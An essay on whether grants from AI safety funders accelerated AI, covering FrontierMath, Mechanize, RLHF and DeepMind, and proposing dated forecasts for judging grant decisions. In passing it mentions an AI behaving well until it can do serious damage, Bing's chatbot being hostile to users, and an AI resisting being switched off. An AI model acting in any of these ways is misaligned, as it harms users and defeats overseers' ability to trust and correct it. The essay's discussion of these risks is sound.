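FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, made up of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath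 was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known about the funding either. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported on the backlash.

Epoch AI responded with *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could also see all the solutions except 50, which Epoch was holding back to test models independently. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. But Epoch had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them.

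The dispute over FrontierMath was mainly about honesty. One argument that it also sped up AI is that developers improve what they can measure, so a private set of hard problems would help OpenAI find out which training methods work. But OpenAI could easily have bought such a set elsewhere. Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem, so the fees for 300 problems would have been about $300,000 at most. The benchmark also showed the public how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

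Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up and others may slow it down. It takes no position on whether AI progress is good, and says it chooses projects for what they add to public understanding. It also tries to charge companies at least as much as a consultant would, to avoid subsidising them. That pricing is a good answer to the accusation that Open Philanthropy's money paid for OpenAI's benchmark, although the general support helped Epoch build the staff and reputation that made it worth hiring.

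A funder that wants to reduce AI risk should expect a grantee with no view on AI progress to speed it up occasionally. But to fault Open Philanthropy on these grounds for a particular grant to Epoch, a reviewer would need evidence that Epoch had already taken that neutral position when it received the grant.

Epoch approached several possible funders before making its agreement with OpenAI. A foundation that paid for FrontierMath could have insisted that no AI company own the problems, so in this case a larger grant might have lowered the risk.

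According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the $70,000 grant was for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some of the problems, and for checks that the tests captured everything AI models could do. The ownership of the problems was public by then, so Open Philanthropy could foresee that a better benchmark would be of some use to OpenAI. But the grant was small, and a comparison with human mathematicians is at least as useful to everyone else as to OpenAI.

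### Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to found Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they explained that the company would build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. They noted that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and said they wanted to realise the potential of automating that work "as soon as possible". Acceleration was therefore the plan rather than a side effect. One of their backers, the investor Nat Friedman, had also paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath.

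Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, described the reaction to Besiroglu's announcement. Some people feared that Mechanize would damage Epoch's reputation, and one of Epoch's own directors commented sarcastically, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025). Some effective altruists saw a repeat of Anthropic, in which people from their own circles founded a company that would make AI more capable. The founders argue that automation could create vast abundance and much higher living standards. If they are right, acceleration may be worth having, but that doesn't affect whether Open Philanthropy could have foreseen it.

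Open Philanthropy knew in June 2022 that people could leave an organisation it had funded and start an AI company, because the Amodeis had done that. It could also have worked out that people who study what limits AI progress learn things valuable to anyone who wants to speed it up. But the same is true of nearly all AI research, including safety research, and a funder that refused every such grant would have little left to support. A more reasonable precaution was to ask Epoch's leaders whether they wanted powerful AI to come sooner and what they might do after Epoch, though their answers in 2022 might not have predicted what they did three years later.

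The $8.5 million grant is very unlikely to have caused Mechanize, although it looks the worst because it came in the same month as the launch. The founders had already gained their experience at Epoch, and the new money would mostly pay the people who stayed. If Open Philanthropy made its decision before 17 April, it could have asked whether any senior staff were about to leave. The answer would have helped it judge how much Epoch could do with the money, even if asking did not change the founders' plans.

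In October 2026 the funder gave Epoch another $22.7 million, more than all the grants in the table put together. FrontierMath and Mechanize were public knowledge by then, so someone who thinks they make Epoch a bad bet can criticise this grant without relying on hindsight, but should judge the earlier grants more gently.

### A safety technique that helped to sell AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from an AI model, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This is one reason ChatGPT usually tries to answer a question, whereas the earlier GPT-3 might respond with more questions.

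Some philanthropic money went to the people and ideas behind RLHF before OpenAI existed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, chose 37 research teams to receive about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Paul Christiano was one of the recipients. The projects in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* ranged from AI forecasting to ethics for robots. At least one was about getting AI to act as a human operator would have wanted, but none of the summaries listed a better chatbot as an expected result.

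Christiano did most of his work on RLHF at OpenAI, which he joined full-time in 2017. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was general support, so some of it probably helped pay for this work. RLHF was also the kind of research that Holden Karnofsky had planned to encourage from the board. A critic who blames Open Philanthropy for RLHF is therefore blaming it for part of the OpenAI grant, and should not count the harm twice. Earmarking the money for safety would not have helped either, since RLHF was safety research.

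In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had done that research. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they would approve of. He expected this to fail in some cases, such as when people can't tell whether an action is good, or when an AI behaves well until it can do serious damage. But he thought few researchers would work on those problems while the basic method seemed impractical, so he wanted to show that it worked.

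He also estimated the harm. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought RLHF had not yet made much difference to companies' income, and that other people would have developed it once it did. He also thought that holding back useful AI would only make progress more sudden later.

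### The dispute over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who later compiled the OpenAI emails, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he believed RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. No other leading laboratory had set up RLHF for itself by then except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

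Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use, was built for conversation, and showed people how good language models had already become, which they would have found out before long anyway. He expected that OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model to imitate good conversations.

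Habryka's and Christiano's views turned out to be closer than they first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and because he feared the effects of the race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would have given it a much smaller share.

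A test seemed to come the following month, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that was often hostile to users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives were not good enough to sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that some older models without RLHF did not. A third suggestion was that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. Preventing bad answers could matter a lot to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

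If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the early work did less harm and less good. Christiano answered that starting early let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. But he admitted that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models as weak as GPT-3, and that safety researchers could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He had expected some of his more ambitious methods to work on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need.

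### What a funder could have predicted about RLHF in 2017

All these estimates were made after ChatGPT's release. In 2017 RLHF did not look much like a product. OpenAI's first experiments used video games and simulated robots, and most of the machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He and a colleague tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results were not promising enough to continue on a larger scale.

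Even so, an AI that does what people want is easier to sell than one that doesn't, so a funder could have predicted in 2017 that RLHF would have some commercial value if it worked, though not how much. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, his team had improved the method enough that it seemed ready for use in products, and anyone reviewing the work then should have taken its commercial value seriously.

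Habryka remembered warning people that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI. He also remembered Christiano replying that if this were true, people who wanted to make AI more capable would already be working on RLHF, though he said he might have misremembered the details. He dated these arguments to the two years before the discussion, so they don't show what anybody expected in 2017.

### How DeepMind met its first big investor

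The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, used to hold an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Some critics say the institute's early donors accidentally helped launch DeepMind, because DeepMind's founders met their investors through the institute and its events.

The claim is mostly right. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Demis Hassabis giving a talk on ways to build AI in August 2010, at a conference hall beside San Francisco Bay. *Book Review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg took him to the Summit, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute, introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, confirm the introduction but do not mention the Summit. They write that Hassabis came to a cocktail party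 at Thiel's house hoping to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm then agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million.

According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, the two men met at the conference itself, and Thiel funded it. If so, one of the event's donors was also the investor, and he presumably knew what he was paying for when he backed DeepMind. The evidence for Yudkowsky's introduction is better than the evidence that the conference was essential.

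Some versions of the story also overstate the role of Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Replying to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said he did not invest in DeepMind's first round. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

It is hard to know how much the introduction mattered. Hassabis had been preparing to meet Thiel for a year, so he might have reached him another way. But few people were interested in AI in 2010, and *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same biography, treats Thiel's investment as a bet against prevailing opinion. An introduction to one of the few willing investors could have been worth a lot.

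Getting from there to the race of 2023 took many more decisions. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him that dangerous machines could follow people to Mars. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million, possibly because Musk had boasted to Google's Larry Page about his investment. Musk then fell out with Page over the dangers of AI and helped to found OpenAI, which released ChatGPT twelve years after Hassabis met Thiel. A donor to the institute in 2010 could not have predicted these events.

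A donor might still have predicted that a conference about advanced AI would help somebody build it. Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas, according to GiveWell (2011). To influence AI developers, the institute had to bring them to its events, where they could also meet rich people interested in AI. The unexpected route would not by itself excuse the donors. But in 2010 the chance that any one conference would lead to an important AI company was tiny, and cancelling the conference would also have meant losing its benefits.

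Unlike the donors, Yudkowsky knew that Hassabis wanted to build AGI, and he would have lost almost nothing by declining to make the introduction. However, DeepMind's founders took the dangers seriously and believed that this made them the right people to build AGI. Yudkowsky could reasonably have preferred them to somebody who had never thought about the risks. People later made much the same argument for OpenAI.

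An apparent warning came in May 2012, when Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that accepting the institute's ideas would make an AI disaster more likely, and that withholding money from it was probably better for its own mission than donating. This was two years too late to affect Thiel's investment. Karnofsky worried that the institute encouraged people to build AI that acts by itself instead of tools that only give advice, but he did not warn that it would help AI companies find investors.

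### What makes acceleration easier to foresee

The table includes the OpenAI grant for comparison.

| Case | Directness of the route | Warnings beforehand | Time to the alleged harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant | Direct: the grantee was building advanced AI. | Several about races and openness, none about the grant | Nearly six years, to the race of 2023 | Acceleration was likely enough to count, but did not clearly outweigh the possible good. |
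| Epoch AI and FrontierMath | Fairly indirect: OpenAI bought a benchmark from a group that Open Philanthropy supported. | None specific to the benchmark before 2025 | Two and a half years from the first grant | Hard to foresee in 2022; easy to foresee, but minor, by March 2025 |
| Epoch AI and Mechanize | Indirect: staff left and founded a company. | The example of Anthropic | Under three years from the first grant | Foreseeable as a possibility, but a weak reason to refuse the early grants |
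| RLHF | Fairly direct: the research made AI safer and easier to sell. | Little sign in 2017 of its commercial importance | More than five years from the start of the work at OpenAI | Some commercial value was foreseeable, but not the success of ChatGPT. |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute and DeepMind | Remote: an introduction, then many other people's decisions | None about investors | Months to DeepMind's funding, over twelve years to the race | Not foreseeable by ordinary donors; Yudkowsky could have seen more |

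The time between a grant and the alleged harm is a poor guide to how foreseeable the harm was. Mechanize appeared sooner after Epoch's first grant than the AI race did after OpenAI's, but it was harder to predict. OpenAI only had to succeed at what it was already trying to do, while three researchers had to change careers, agree on a plan and find investors for Epoch's early grants to lead to Mechanize.

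The route matters more, especially how many people must make new decisions along the way and whether they already have a reason to make them. A funder can predict that a company will use research that improves its products, because the company wants to make money. It is much harder to predict that two billionaires will quarrel about the future of humanity at a birthday party and that one of them will help start a laboratory.

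Acceleration is also easier to foresee when an AI company would pay for what the grant produces. This applies to RLHF and FrontierMath, though both were useful for safety too. A funder can ask who else would want the results, who will own them, and how soon others would produce them anyway. If an AI company could easily buy the same thing elsewhere, the grant will probably do little to speed that company up.

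What a funder should foresee also changes with experience. In 2010 hardly anyone had seen a safety organisation help launch a leading AI company. After Anthropic was founded, a funder had good reason to ask what a grantee's staff might do next. After FrontierMath, a funder would be careless to pay for a benchmark without asking who will own the questions.

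## Keeping records that let judgment be told from luck

A funder that has learned from FrontierMath to ask who will own the results should also write down the answer. Otherwise a reviewer ten years later can't tell whether the funder got a misleading answer or never asked. Much of the argument about the OpenAI grant has this problem, because the public documents don't show whether anyone asked what the endorsement would do.

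### What to write down before paying

The most useful record is a short list of forecasts, each with a probability and a date for checking it. Some should be about harm. The funder should also write down the strongest objection it has heard, its reply to that objection, and what evidence would change its mind.

Suppose a funder is considering a $20 million grant to an invented AI laboratory, in return for a seat on the board. On 1 February 2027, before deciding, it might write:

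| Outcome | Chance with the grant | Chance without it | Check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers examine the laboratory's next major model before release. | 70% | 50% | 1 February 2028 |
| The board delays a release against the chief executive's wishes. | 12% | 4% | 1 February 2029 |
| The laboratory hires at least 40 capabilities researchers. | 45% | 40% | 1 February 2028 |
| The laboratory has one of the five best models on an index named in the file. | 22% | 20% | 1 February 2029 |
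| A rival's leaders publicly give the laboratory's progress as a reason for hurrying a release. | 11% | 10% | 1 February 2029 |

The strongest objection might come from a researcher who gets no money from the funder and thinks the grant will persuade careful people to work on making AI more powerful. The funder could answer that 18 of the last 20 people offered jobs at the laboratory accepted, so few needed persuading. It could add that it will refuse the grant if more than three of those 18 say they hesitated because of safety, and stop paying after a year if new recruits say the grant changed their minds.

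This answer may be wrong, but a later reviewer could see what the funder believed and whether it had checked. The funder should date and lock the file, and put any later thoughts in a separate note. The file should also give the day the funder committed to the grant, which is still uncertain in OpenAI's case.

In the table, the funder forecasts visible steps towards speeding up AI, because nobody could check a forecast that "the grant speeds up AI". The gap between the two columns is the funder's estimate of its own effect, but for any one grant, only one column can be compared with what happens. A funder that turns down some applicants can check the second column on them, though imperfectly, since they will differ from the applicants it funds.

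Probabilities alone don't explain a decision, because a 1% rise in the chance of a race may matter more than a 20% rise in the chance of outside testing. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have reviewers of science grants predict both the probability of each outcome and its value. An AI safety funder could do the same, even if its estimates of value are very rough. Someone reviewing the grant later could then see whether the funder had thought a race unlikely, or had thought it likely but not very harmful, as Holden Karnofsky may have in 2017.

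### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the result. It is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the funder gives outside testing a 70% chance and the testing takes place, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't take place, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average. Somebody who says 50% every time will always score 0.25.

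Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90% to sound confident gives a worse expected score, 0.25, because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. A forecaster who says 50% about every event in a set where half of them happen is perfectly calibrated but useless. Good forecasters also give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't, which is called resolution.

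### Open Philanthropy's own scores

Open Philanthropy has kept such forecasts for longer than most funders. It began experimenting with them in early 2016, about a year before the OpenAI grant, according to its *Internal Forecasts*.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the results. By 16 March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

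The staff were fairly well calibrated except when they were nearly certain. Events to which they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. In Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides from the same month, the average score breaks down into three parts:

0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

The 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were, since about half of them happened. Poor calibration added only 0.004. Resolution subtracted 0.037 out of a possible 0.250, so the staff were much better at knowing how unsure they were than at telling which events would happen. Prieto reports that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. They didn't seem to be getting more accurate over time.

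These scores may overstate how well the staff forecast. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and could choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt without meaning to. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many of them about grants that Open Philanthropy might still renew, so the scored ones were not a random sample.

The 2022 figures appear to be the latest the funder has published. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting projects on 30 March 2026, but says its own grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grants.

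GiveWell has been more open about individual forecasts and publishes them on its grant pages. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Of the things GiveWell had thought 10–20% likely, 25% happened. It was slightly too optimistic about likely events and often underestimated how long work would take. It couldn't score some forecasts on time because they depended on analyses it hadn't finished. A funder should therefore forecast outcomes that somebody will measure anyway.

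### Forecasts of harm

Good scores on these forecasts would not show that a funder can foresee harm. Open Philanthropy did suggest on its form that staff scan their write-ups for "expectations or worries" to make predictions about. But none of the examples it published is about a grant making something worse. They are about hiring, new offices, commitments to cage-free eggs, a vaccine trial, renewals and whether an expert would think well of the work. There may be forecasts of harm among the other 2,800 or so, but the section for predictions was optional, so an investigator could leave out an uncomfortable one.

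The forecasts' short time spans are also a problem. Only 13% extended four or more years ahead, but the race that critics blame on the OpenAI grant began nearly six years after it. Most forecasts about that grant would have come due while OpenAI was still fairly obscure.

Even a funder that forecasts harm could badly underestimate it with little effect on its Brier score. Suppose a certain harm follows 5% of grants, and a funder always gives it a 1% chance. Its average score will be only 0.0016 worse than if it had said 5%. Saying 70% for milestones that happen half the time worsens the score by 0.04, or 25 times as much. So a funder could underestimate disasters fivefold and still score well overall if it was good at predicting more routine outcomes, such as whom its grantees would hire. Prieto makes the general point that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, partly because an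 event's probability has nothing to do with its importance.

A funder could deal with some of this by requiring at least one forecast of harm for every large grant and reporting those scores separately. Someone other than the investigator should pick the question. Otherwise the scores may stop being a good measure once investigators try to do well on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Prieto worried about this because Open Philanthropy's investigators both chose and scored their own questions.

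### Why twenty grants reveal little

A reviewer might prefer to skip the forecasts and count how many grants succeeded. But hits-based funders make too few grants for this to work well. Suppose that one funder's grants each have a 10% chance of success and a worse funder's have only a 5% chance. If the grants are independent, the chance of no successes in twenty is

0.9²⁰ = 12% for the better funder, and

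0.95²⁰ = 36% for the worse one.

A blank record is therefore about three times as likely from the worse funder. A reviewer who had thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of dealing with the worse one at 75%. That is useful evidence, but a weak basis for ending somebody's career. A single success would hardly clear the funder either, since the worse funder gets exactly one 38% of the time and the better funder 27%. The odds that this is the worse funder would reach twenty to one only after 56 failures in a row.

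AI grants are even less informative because they aren't independent. Many of them pay off only if the same thing turns out to be true, such as that AI companies will adopt safety methods developed elsewhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this is true, and that otherwise every grant fails. To keep the same overall chances, the better funder's grants must succeed 20% of the time when it is true and the worse funder's 10% of the time. The chances of a blank record are then

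0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ = 51% for the better funder, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 56% for the worse one.

Twenty failures are now almost no help in telling the funders apart. Harms can also share a cause. If a race breaks out between laboratories, a dozen grants that helped any of them may look like mistakes at once, although the funder failed to foresee only one event.

Forecasts help because each grant can supply several, and many come due within two years. Twenty grants with five forecasts each provide a hundred results to score instead of twenty. These forecasts also share risks, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. But a reviewer can reduce this overlap by asking about different things, such as a laboratory's hiring, its board and its rivals' behaviour.

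### Reviewing a file without its result

The forecasts are most useful if a funder splits the review between two people. The first reads only the file as it stood on the day of the decision. She writes down whether she would have made the grant, what she thinks the main risks were, and how likely each was. The second collects the results, scores the forecasts, and tries to work out what the grant changed. They compare notes only after both have finished.

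If the first reader's verdict doesn't match the result, the explanation is probably luck or a risk that nobody had thought of. The first reader should not see the second reader's notes until she has finished, because she would learn a lot from even a hint such as "this one is controversial."

The files should include successes, failures and applications that the funder rejected. Someone should remove the decision from each file so that the first reader doesn't know which applications were rejected. Looking at rejections is the only way to find out whether a funder is too cautious. If several rejected projects found money elsewhere and did well, the funder may be missing good opportunities. If some of them did serious harm, the funder deserves credit for refusing. The funder should also pick the files at random, since a list of memorable cases will be full of disasters and triumphs.

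This works for a small grant to an unknown group, but no reader today can forget how AI developed. Someone who reads a 2017 plan to train larger language models knows that such models worked, even if OpenAI's name is hidden and the reader is asked to ignore the outcome. The first reading should therefore happen early, ideally within a few months of the grant. A funder could have an outsider assess its biggest grants before anybody knows the results, and keep the assessments for later.

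It is too late to do this for the OpenAI grant. The nearest substitute might be a language model trained only on text from before March 2017, so that it has no information about ChatGPT. A reviewer could give it the public documents and ask how likely it was that OpenAI would make a race worse. Before trusting the answer, the reviewer should test the model's calibration on several hundred unrelated questions about 2017 to 2022.

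It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the model. Web pages often keep their original date after someone edits them, as happened with Scott Alexander's essay on OpenAI and Karnofsky's post on hits-based giving. People who train the model to answer questions may use examples written years later. The reviewer's own questions can also reveal the answer, since asking whether a chatbot could set off a race suggests that one did. If the model does suspiciously well on surprising events, such as the pandemic of 2020, it has probably seen later text.

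Even a model with no leaks would have only public information, so it could estimate what a well-read outsider might have predicted, but not what Karnofsky could have learned by asking his housemates. If it gave a race a low probability, that might mean that the race was hard to foresee or that the model wasn't very good.

### How AI safety funders keep records now

Funders are now giving away far more money and deciding faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's AI safety grants rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematician to set up an AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed helps if powerful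 AI is close, because a good project that waits too long may never start. But the written record matters more when fewer people question a decision. Writing five forecasts and a paragraph on the best objection would take an hour or two, which is feasible even in a 12-day investigation.

Grantmakers judge mostly by rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted certain grants as mistaken or harmful, for example because advocacy had caused a political backlash. Such regret is easy to mistake for evidence of bad judgment, especially if nobody wrote down how likely a backlash seemed when the grant was made.

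In 2025 the head of an AI policy group that had failed to get money from several of these funders complained that they had no formal criteria. Traditional foundations often score each application on specific things, such as experience or results per dollar, and publish the scoring sheet. The critic wanted AI safety funders to do the same and to explain in writing whenever they overruled the scores. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, including whether applicants understood the risks of their own projects, but it weighed them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, managers scored each application from −5 to +5 without a common list of what earned a high score.

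One grantmaker replied that applicants would chase the points, for instance by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once hoped to compare projects by how many millionths they reduced the probability of a catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

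The critic had a personal stake, but a scoring sheet with a line for acceleration would have been useful in 2017, because somebody would have had to assess that risk in writing. It would not have shown whether the assessment was any good. A funder that wants to learn from its mistakes needs forecasts more than points, because it can check a forecast, such as a 10% chance that a rival will hurry a release, against what happens, at least over many grants. It can't do that with a score of eight out of ten for "strategic judgment".

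The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs money from Jaan Tallinn, already records each evaluator's estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant. Software turns these estimates into grants. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators in three groups recommended $34.33 million this way in 2025. The fund published how much each group recommended. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main group recommended $46,000 and another group $1,561,000. Publishing such differences helps later reviewers see that a grant was contested. But nobody can score the estimates against what happened, because they measure value and don't forecast events.

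Reviews after the fact are rarer. *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 forum post, criticised a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in July 2022 for a video game explaining why an AI might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, there was no sign of the game. The grant's evaluator called it "bad in-retrospect" but pointed out that most early projects of this kind fail. That may be a fair defence, but without a forecast from 2022, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator had expected a 10% or a 60% chance of success. One reader suggested labelling long shots in advance, so that funders could not apply the label only to failures.

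Grantees of that fund report on their progress every six months, but a fund manager said there was too little time to publish proper reviews. An outside review need not cost much. A reader of *Review of Past Grants* proposed spending 2% of the money on one. For a fund giving $1 million a year, that would pay for several months' work every three years. The same share of Coefficient Giving's planned AI safety grants for 2026 would be $20 million. Manifund, which gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to hand out, has published its own review. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* discusses grants that Manifund thinks were great and others that were not such good fits.

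Secrecy limits how much funders can publish. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of at Coefficient Giving are too sensitive to describe. Outsiders can't check those successes, and a funder could use the same secrecy to hide its failures. To address this, a funder could let a reviewer who has never had its money, and doesn't want any, read a random sample of its files in confidence and publish only the scores.
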